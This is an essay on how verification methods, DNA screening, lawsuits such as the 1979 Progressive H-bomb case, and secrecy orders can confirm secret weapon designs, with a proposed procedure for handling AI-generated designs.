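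A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, according to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015). It is attractive for warheads because a device can't leak secret measurements it never makes.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the principle with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets in private, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too, because if Alice had rigged one pair, he would have had only a one in ten chance of leaving it until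 last. He doesn't know how many marbles the tenth pair holds. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts again. Equal totals show that the bags held the same number of marbles, but he can't work out what that number was.

The same three researchers proposed a version for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses neutrons, which pass through an object and leave an image on a set of detectors, much as X-rays do. The image would reveal the design, so nobody records it by itself. The inspection goes as follows:

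1. In private, the host loads each set of detectors with a negative of the reference warhead's image. Detectors that will receive few neutrons through the warhead start with a high count.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference and which on the object under inspection.
3. The host exposes both objects to neutrons, and each image adds to the negative already on the detectors.
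4. Both sides count. If an object matches its negative, every detector shows the same total, which the two sides agreed in advance.

The random choice in the second step deters cheating. A host with a fake warhead could prepare a negative of the fake, but wouldn't know whether the inspector would use it on the fake or on the reference. The inspector can be 50% confident after one round and 95% confident after five, according to slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015).

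When the objects match, the inspector sees the agreed total everywhere, apart from random variation. She could have generated such numbers without the inspection, so she learns nothing about the warhead from them. If the host set the negatives to exact values, however, the totals would vary less at detectors that received fewer neutrons through the warhead, and over many inspections this difference would reveal the warhead's image. The host therefore makes the negatives with neutrons too, so that the variation depends only on the agreed total.

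*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors and no nuclear material. The matching pattern gave readings consistent with chance, and three of the four altered patterns clearly failed. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and the readings showed a deviation that a matching pattern would produce about 1.3% of the time. The team suggested a stricter test or more repetitions to detect such small changes. The experiment used one angle and one neutron energy, so it demonstrated the principle but not a system ready for real warheads.

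CONFIDANTE, a later method from Sandia National Laboratories, avoids loading secret information into the instrument. R&D World reports that the method lets the inspector take the measurement in real time without seeing design data.

The guarantee in the Princeton experiment holds only when the objects match. If they differ, some of their features appear in the totals, as Philippe and colleagues acknowledge. I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* describes another neutron method whose image is essentially blank for a real warhead but shows details if the warhead isn't real. Revealing these details is tolerable in an inspection because an honest host expects a match every time, and the risk of exposure discourages a dishonest one. A developer's model may be wrong most of the time, so an evaluator would need a digital method that also hides the details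 of a mismatch.

### Screening DNA orders against a hidden list

DNA screening resembles an AI assessment more closely, because the customer supplies the design. Companies that make synthetic DNA want to refuse orders for dangerous pathogens. Their customers want to keep the orders private, and the list of hazards could help someone cause harm.

The simplest way to hide the list would be to publish a hash of each entry, which is a code that is very hard to turn back into the original text. A supplier could hash each order and look for the same code on the list, but anyone else could check guesses the same way. If a government published the hash of the invented weapon design, a laptop could hash all 1,024 candidates and find the right one in less than a second.

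*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which prevents such private guessing by making the scrambling depend on a secret key. Several computers, called keyservers, each hold part of the key. The supplier sends them a disguised order, which they help to scramble without access to the original. The supplier then checks the scrambled order against a database of hazards scrambled with the same key. The table shows who should learn what, based on the security goals that Sherman, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, inferred from the designers' white paper.

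| Party | What it learns | What it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the supplier fills the order | The list |
| Supplier | The order, and whether it matches a hazard | The list |
| Keyservers and database | That someone has made a query | The order, or the list in readable form |
| Curator, who compiles the list | The list | The orders |

A refusal therefore tells the customer that something in the order is probably on the list. This usually reveals little, because public documents already describe most known hazards. For that reason, SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, except for the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. But an earlier summary on SecureDNA's website called for secrecy "at the highest possible level while preserving usability". Sherman and colleagues also consider secrecy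 important, and note that a much simpler system would be enough if the list could be public.

The exception for new hazards is the case that resembles rederivation. If a customer guessed that an unfamiliar sequence was dangerous, a refusal would support the guess. The supplier can't hide the refusal, since screening is meant to stop the delivery. It could blame a technical fault, but that excuse would work only if the supplier refused harmless orders just as often.

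A hidden list also needs a limit on queries, because someone with unlimited queries would eventually learn what was on it. Sherman and colleagues found that a weakness in how SecureDNA's computers identified one another could undermine its query limits, although the cryptography was sound. Version 1.1.0 of the software includes their fix. SecureDNA also changes part of its list from time to time, so some of what an outsider has learned goes out of date. A government couldn't protect a secret weapon design this way, because it can't change which design works.

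### When the answer is the secret

In a warhead inspection, the host supplies the objects and the inspector has no description of their contents. She learns from a green light that two hidden objects are alike, but not what either looks like. A developer already has the entire rederived design in its logs, so it learns from a green light what the reference looks like. An inspector would learn the same thing if she could bring a mock-up of her own guess and have the host compare it with a real warhead.

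Cryptographers want a proof to accept true claims and reject false ones as reliably as possible, but here a more reliable answer reveals more about the secret design. When the cleared expert answered "correct", with a likelihood ratio of 19, the developer's confidence rose from 60% to 97%. A machine that showed green for 95% of right designs and 0.1% of wrong ones would have a likelihood ratio of 950 and raise the same 60% to 99.9%. If the machine also supplied a zero-knowledge proof that it had carried out the comparison as specified, the developer could no longer suspect the government of bluffing.

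Cryptography doesn't restrict what someone can infer from several answers. A developer that submitted all 1,024 candidates would find the right one however well the machine protected the reference. If the machine showed how many choices in each submission were correct, ten submissions would be enough.

### Why two texts rarely match

Design documents are much less regular than warhead images, which a machine can compare detector by detector, or DNA, which has an alphabet of four letters. A program that measured how similar the wording was would misjudge two outputs that described the same design in different units and a different order without sharing a sentence. It would also misjudge two outputs that were identical except for one word that changed the fourth choice from B to A.

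DNA screening has begun to face a similar difficulty. Able, Alexanian and colleagues warn in *Beyond Sequence Similarity* that AI design tools challenge the usual practice of looking for sequences that resemble known hazards, and they argue for screening by function.

Instead of comparing prose, an evaluator could first reduce each output to a form with one box for each design choice. The form would have to use broad public headings, or its boxes would reveal which choices matter. A cleared expert could fill it in, but she would see the design and could react to it. A language model could fill it in instead, with some errors. If the model read each of ten choices correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole form right only 82% of the time, so nearly one in five right designs would fail to match. Requiring only nine of the ten boxes to match would accept 98%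 of right designs, but would usually also accept a wrong design that differs from the reference in only one choice.

Even a perfect comparison shows only whether a design matches the reference, not whether it works. Suppose 32 of the 1,024 candidates work, but the government has built only four of them. A machine that compared outputs with those four would show red for the other 28, and the developer might then treat a working design as harmless. A physicist who understood why the four designs worked might recognise some of the others, so an expert, or a model with similar knowledge, still has to judge the physics.

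### What cryptography can still protect

These methods can protect the developer's data from the government. Anthropic and NNSA tested their classifier on synthetic prompts because neither could show the other its real material. With a system like SecureDNA, they could in principle compare real conversations with a secret list, and only NNSA would learn which ones matched. The US government has chosen a similar approach to reporting DNA orders. Under a policy of 5 November 2026 for federally funded life sciences, screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

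Sending the answer only to the government keeps it from the developer until the government acts on it. If an official asks the developer to delete a particular conversation, for example, the developer learns that the conversation matched. The developer also can't see what is on the list, which might include subjects unrelated to weapons, so a cleared auditor would have to check the list on the developer's behalf.

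Cryptography can also keep the reference off reviewers' computers. If several agencies each held part of the key, a thief who broke into one reviewer's machine would find neither the design nor the full key to decrypt it. Someone would still have to enter the unencrypted reference at the start. The query limit would also have to apply to reviewers, because an insider who could test all 1,024 candidates would soon recover the reference.

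Cryptography is probably most useful here for releasing only a total. A program could compare 2,000 outputs with the reference, add up the matches and display only the band that contains the total. Even its operator wouldn't see the verdict on any one output, and so couldn't reveal it by accident or under pressure. The evaluator would still need wide bands, noise and a limit on reports, because encryption doesn't stop a developer from changing one output and asking for a new total.

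Cryptography can make it harder to tamper with an assessment afterwards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads under a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. It combines zero-knowledge proofs with commitments, which let a sender fix information without revealing it and prevent the sender from changing it later. An evaluator could commit to the reference and the scoring rules before a test, and then prove that the reported band followed from them. The commitment to the reference would need added random data, or anyone could find the right design by trying all 1,024 candidates. Outsiders could then check that nobody had changed the reference or the total, but they would still have to trust the government that the reference was a working design.

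## Restricting a design without vouching for it

Standing replies, noisy totals and encrypted comparisons work when a developer has agreed to them, but someone about to publish a design may not have agreed to any of them. Asking this person not to publish suggests that the design is worth suppressing, and a government that goes to court may have to prove that it is. The US government faced this problem in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

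### From a request for checking to a lawsuit

Morland was a freelance writer with five college science courses and no security clearance. On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent his article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. The trial judge, Warren (1979), recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that the department's general counsel telephoned on 1 March to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States and help other nations. Warren also recorded that an assistant secretary met the editors the next day and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could publish the rest.

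According to *The H-Bomb Secret* (Knoll, Morland and colleagues, 1979), the magazine's own account of the case, the department declined to verify the article's accuracy. The editors could still infer a good deal, because although even a wrong design can be Restricted Data on a broad reading of the law, it is much less likely to help another country. Accepting the offer to rewrite the article would have told them more, since they could have compared the edited copy with the original to see which passages mattered. They refused, but later learned which portions the government wanted to cut. The first two portions came to eleven lines, according to an affidavit in the case.

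On 7 March the magazine's lawyer announced that the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren issued a temporary order against publication. Any newspaper reader could now learn that officials objected, which few people had known before.

The lawsuit was informative because the government had been selective. The magazine's lawyers counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the three ideas the government wanted to protect, and the government had not sued over any of them. Suppose a foreign scientist gives Morland's design a 20% chance of being right and believes the US government would sue over half of all right designs and 1% of wrong ones. The lawsuit then has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises her estimate to 93%, even if she has not read the article.

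### Sworn statements about accuracy

To keep the article out of print, the government filed affidavits, or sworn written statements, from cabinet members and weapons scientists, and left several open to the public. *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979) collects extracts from both sides. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that parts of the article correctly described the essential design and operation of the weapons, "despite a number of technical errors". Another government witness, Jack Rosengren, compared the type of design in the article with the alternatives.

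These statements gave readers more than confirmation. Bethe's showed that the article was right in its essentials and contained mistakes worth looking for, and Rosengren's comparison added new information. The government witness who probably revealed the least was an official who admitted he had no scientific training and was relying on the other affidavits.

The defence confirmed the article too. Its witnesses argued that a competent physicist could work out the same ideas from public sources, one of them said within hours. That argument implied that the ideas were correct, and several of these witnesses worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory. One witness conceded in an affidavit that the material "correctly identifies the general method", but insisted that no country could build a weapon from it. Five other physicists revealed much less about the article in their statements, because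 they had no clearances and could not legally read it.

Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, who had all sworn statements critical of the government's case, protested in a letter to Senator John Glenn. Several student newspapers printed it, including The Michigan Daily, which ran it beside its editorial *Dubious energy relief* (1979). The scientists wrote that the public affidavits, read together, identified the design idea that the government was suing to protect. Copies of the disputed article had already reached Australia, and the affidavits had now confirmed its accuracy. The government had classified half of an affidavit by Theodore Postol, one of the four, but left his list of references public, with page numbers, even after someone pointed this out.

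The Argonne scientists also said that consistent protection would have required officials to classify the references and allow no statement that drew attention to any design idea or ruled one out. This is close to the Department of Energy's present rule against comments. The four scientists suspected that the government might have confirmed the article deliberately, to make it seem more dangerous and win a legal precedent. They offered no proof, and carelessness under a tight deadline would explain the affidavits just as well.

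The scientists' protest made the leak worse. It gathered scattered statements into one short letter, and the government then classified the letter, which suggested that the scientists had combined the statements correctly. Seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. An insider who notices a confirmation can easily repeat it by complaining in public. The evaluator's staff therefore need a private channel for such complaints and someone obliged to act on them.

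### Why the government did not stay silent

Government witnesses believed the article would help other countries whether or not anyone vouched for it. Warren agreed that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. According to one government affidavit, those countries had taken two to nine years to move from a fission weapon to a hydrogen bomb, so a shortcut could be valuable.

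On this view, staying silent would have let everyone read a largely correct description. Objecting would reveal that the description was right, but most people would never see it. This reasoning is sound as long as the article stays unpublished.

The law also pushed the government towards confirming the article. US courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has allowed for narrow exceptions, such as reports of troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions about Vietnam, and two justices wanted proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The Atomic Energy Act separately lets the government seek an order against someone who is about to disclose Restricted Data and has reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United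 States. Warren held that the government had met both standards.

The statute's definition of Restricted Data may cover a design because of its subject, but under the constitutional test the government must show harm, and a design that is wrong would do little. The most direct way to show harm is to show that the design is right. When a court demands strong evidence to protect free speech, it therefore pushes the government to confirm more of the design.

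On 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order barring publication while the case continued. He believed it was the first of its kind in American history. He wrote in his published findings that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources, and that no public source correctly described the type of design in US weapons. A federal judge had thereby told anyone studying an earlier published description that it was wrong or incomplete.

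### How the case collapsed

In the spring, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government had declassified them by mistake. It took them back and closed the library, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Anyone who had copied the reports now knew they were important.

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was out. He refused in his second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979), dated 15 June. He quoted an earlier ruling that readers treat rumours as unreliable but tend to believe an official "in a position to know". The government had dismissed other publications as a "literature of speculation", and Warren found them too vague to count. The distinction between rumour and official word is a good one, but it also applies to the affidavits,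 in which officials in a position to know had sworn that Morland was right in essentials. His article was therefore no longer speculation. Warren's published opinion also separated the ideas that had already appeared in print from the one that had not.

The lawsuit also created new secrets. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, report that government lawyers described some of their own sealed filings as more sensitive than Morland's article. Defence lawyers and a few of their scientific advisers had permission to read such filings. By September, officials suspected that someone had leaked them to Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had written an 18-page letter about the case to another senator. One unnamed source cited similar wording, but writers who use the same public sources can produce similar text, and the defence lawyers denied leaking anything.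 If the government had not sued, the sealed filings would not have existed and nobody would have had to guard them.

The search for leaks also gave readers clues about the accuracy of Morland's account. Officials suspected that a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had received help, because his articles repeated some of Morland's mistakes. The paper's managing editor replied that both men might have used the same public material. Either way, a reader could now look for errors in the passages the two accounts shared. In a public brief, the government also argued that Morland could "write accurately about the H-bomb secret" only because insiders had guided him.

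*The Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed Hansen's letter on 16 September. The next day the Justice Department announced that it would drop its case over Morland's article because the newspaper had published Restricted Data. By giving that reason, the department vouched for Hansen's letter. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article unchanged in November.

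Knoll and colleagues write that the attempt to suppress the article disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. They also say that Morland learned of errors in it, and their reprint of the case materials includes his list of corrections, dated December 1979. According to the editors, the government had conceded that two of its three secret ideas were already public and said that Morland had got the third one wrong. The editors had a motive to make the government look foolish, and they don't say who told Morland about each error, but the government's description of its sealed filings supports part of their claim. Morland submitted a flawed design and had a list of corrections by the end of the year, so he received the kind of help that the no-comment rule forbids.

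The government gained a delay of more than six months. Warren had argued that delay can matter a great deal with weapons of this kind. Nobody can say whether any foreign programme would have used those months, or whether the publicity helped one more than the delay hindered it.

### Whether any restraint could have avoided confirmation

The government could have confirmed much less by sealing every technical affidavit from the first day, limiting its public statements to the subject of the article, and saying nothing about errors, rival designs or who had helped the author. Experts can argue in private. Bethe and Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who supported the defence, debated the article in classified letters. According to their published correspondence (Bethe and Kidder, 2002), the letters had to reach Bethe while he was visiting government sites, because his university could not handle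 classified mail. The government declassified at least one of them in 2001.

As another private route, Warren offered to appoint five mediators with clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have had ten days to settle which passages to delete. The editors declined, and wrote later that the founders had put no mediation process in the Bill of Rights. Mediation would have kept experts' opinions out of the newspapers, but the editors would still have learned which lines the scientists disputed. An all-or-nothing decision on the technical part of the article would have revealed less to them.

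Sealing could not have hidden the lawsuit itself. The defendants would have known about it, and the appeals judges refused even to close their hearing to the public. A lawsuit would reveal nothing about whether a design was right only if the government sued over wrong designs as readily as right ones, which the constitutional test does not allow. A US court order against a single publication therefore almost certainly confirms something, and the government can choose only how much.

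The government could also have said nothing. Ron McCrea, the editor of *The Press Connection*, half suspected that the fuss might never have happened if the magazine had printed the article under a homely title. Readers would have had an article with mistakes in it by Morland, who had little scientific training. He claimed that people in a position to know had confirmed its general accuracy, but readers could not have checked that. However, a country with competent physicists might not have needed anyone to confirm the ideas.

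### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The US government restricts thousands of private inventions without going to court. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office uses a list of subjects to pick out applications for defence agencies to review. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and it can't lift the order until the agency agrees. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counts 6,149 orders in force at the end of 1958, and between 4,100 and 5,100 over the following two decades.

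These orders reveal less to outsiders than a lawsuit does. The Patent Office keeps applications confidential, so the public doesn't see which ones an agency has stopped. There is no public hearing, and no notice like the one in the Federal Register when the Secretary of Energy classifies private information. The inventor still learns something, because an agency issues the order only after its staff have read the application, but the order forbids the inventor to talk.

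The same privacy hides bad decisions. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and agency heads had delegated the judgment to subordinates. Inventors could ask for compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had settled three without litigation. Officials called inventors from outside the defence world "John Does".

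Secrecy orders could also outlast their purpose. In 1963 the government imposed one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of classified scrap would have been expensive, but the order stayed in force until 1975. An evaluator who copies this system's confidentiality should add an expiry date and an outside reviewer. The expiry date should depend on a design's subject, not on its merit, because lifting restrictions early on worthless designs would reveal which designs are not worthless.

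### The inquiry into "Deadline"

Wartime officials had tried restricting a whole subject in advance. In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked thousands of publications and radio stations not to mention atomic fission, uranium, radium and related topics, according to Bunk, a history website. The request was too broad to single out any particular idea, but thousands of editors learned from it that the subject was sensitive.

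In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an atomic bomb. On 8 March a counter-intelligence agent, Arthur Riley, arrived unannounced at the office of the editor, John W. Campbell, according to Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website on the history of science fiction. Berger (1984), in *The Astounding Investigation*, which draws on the investigation's file, adds that Campbell took responsibility and that investigators watched Cartmill's mail. Wellerstein (2014) reports in *Death dust, 1941* that they found nothing compromising.

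Campbell is said to have argued that his magazine had printed atomic stories for years, so stopping suddenly would alert the enemy. According to a *New Yorker* interview from August 1945, quoted in the online discussion *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, he made this argument in reply to a censorship notice and the Army agreed. A fan magazine, *Scientifictionist* (1946), places the argument in the Cartmill inquiry instead. Both versions appeared after the bomb was public, and both may have come from Campbell. Wellerstein writes that the investigators told Campbell to stop talking about atomic bombs, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's agreement. Campbell probably did make the argument, but there is no good evidence that it persuaded anyone.

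He was right about sudden silence, whatever the Army thought. By 1941, Wellerstein notes, several publications had remarked that American scientists had stopped talking about fission after a few years of lively discussion. Readers of those publications could guess the reason for the silence.

The inquiry also lent credibility to a poor design. Wellerstein finds little truth in the story's specifics, and *Old Legends* (Benford 1995) says the bomb would not have worked. Yet after the war fans cited the story as proof that science fiction could predict the future, and Commonplace Facts (2025) still credits it with "eerie accuracy". An official reaction can mislead people as well as inform them, but an evaluator shouldn't count on it to mislead, because false alarms hide real ones only if officials raise them regularly.

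### A procedure for AI output

A developer and an evaluator can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on restrictions before the model writes anything. The restrictions should cover a whole subject, as subject-based marks do, and staff should apply them through safeguards the developer already uses for other purposes. The table lists responses that both sides could agree on in advance.

| Situation | Response | Who else gets the same response |
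|---|---|---|
| A tester obtains a design during an assessment | Staff store it under the subject rule | Testers who obtain nonsense |
| A member of the public asks the model for a design | The model gives its usual refusal | Anyone who asks about the same subject |
| The developer wants to print sample outputs | It leaves out every design | Every developer in the programme |
| An employee posts a design online | The company enforces its confidentiality agreement | Employees who post worthless designs |
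| A stranger posts a design and asks if it is right | The government sends its standing reply | Anyone who asks |

An official who wants the developer to remove a particular output should make her request broad enough that it doesn't single out that output. For example, she could ask for the next scheduled filter update to cover all design questions.

Nobody should offer to edit an output so that the rest can circulate. If an expert strikes out two of ten design choices, the developer learns which ones worry her. If she replaces a correct choice with a harmless one, the developer can compare the two versions and see which option she avoided. Withholding the entire output is safer, as is writing a new public summary from public sources without looking at the output.

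Private safeguards can also let a government suppress speech without meeting the test that Warren had to apply. A company may agree to a broad filter to please officials, and its users can't appeal to a court. Restrictions therefore need published rules and a cleared inspector as much as assessments do. The inspector should be able to overturn a restriction that hides something else, such as a safety failure.

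### When to stay silent

The hard case is a stranger who has signed nothing and is about to publish. A government can compare the likely harm of objecting with the harm of saying nothing. Suppose that, on an invented scale, an unconfirmed design does 20 points of harm if it spreads and a confirmed one does 60. If the government objects and keeps the design out of circulation, people still learn that it exists, which does 5 points of harm. With s for the chance that the suppression holds, objecting is better only if

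5s + 60(1 − s) < 20

so s must be above about 73%. If competent readers could recognise the design as correct without help, the unconfirmed version might do 50 points of harm, and objecting would be worthwhile whenever s was above about 18%.

Much of the dispute over Morland's article is about these two numbers. The government thought that the ideas were dangerous by themselves and that an injunction would hold. Its critics thought that the ideas were easy to find and that official confirmation was the main thing a foreign programme could not get elsewhere. The critics were right that the injunction would not hold. Copies of the article were already abroad, and the press reported that officials had flown to Australia to look into one.

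Suppressing a design is even less likely to work if a public model wrote it, because another user can ask the model for it again. Removing one copy does little unless the developer also restricts what the model says about the subject. If anyone can download the model's files, the developer can't do even that, and objecting to one text would mainly show people which answer to look for.

Like any safe refusal, silence has to follow a rule that officials write before a case arises and that someone without a clearance could apply. For example, they could decide to say nothing about any design that is already on a public website or that more than one outlet holds.

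Such a rule will sometimes let a working design circulate. The government may want an exception for extreme cases, where it goes to court knowing that this will confirm something. It should then act at once, file everything technical under seal, ask for the whole technical part to be withheld, and prepare a plain statement to use if it loses or drops the case. In 1979, a statement like "The government has asked the court to dismiss the case" would have been enough.
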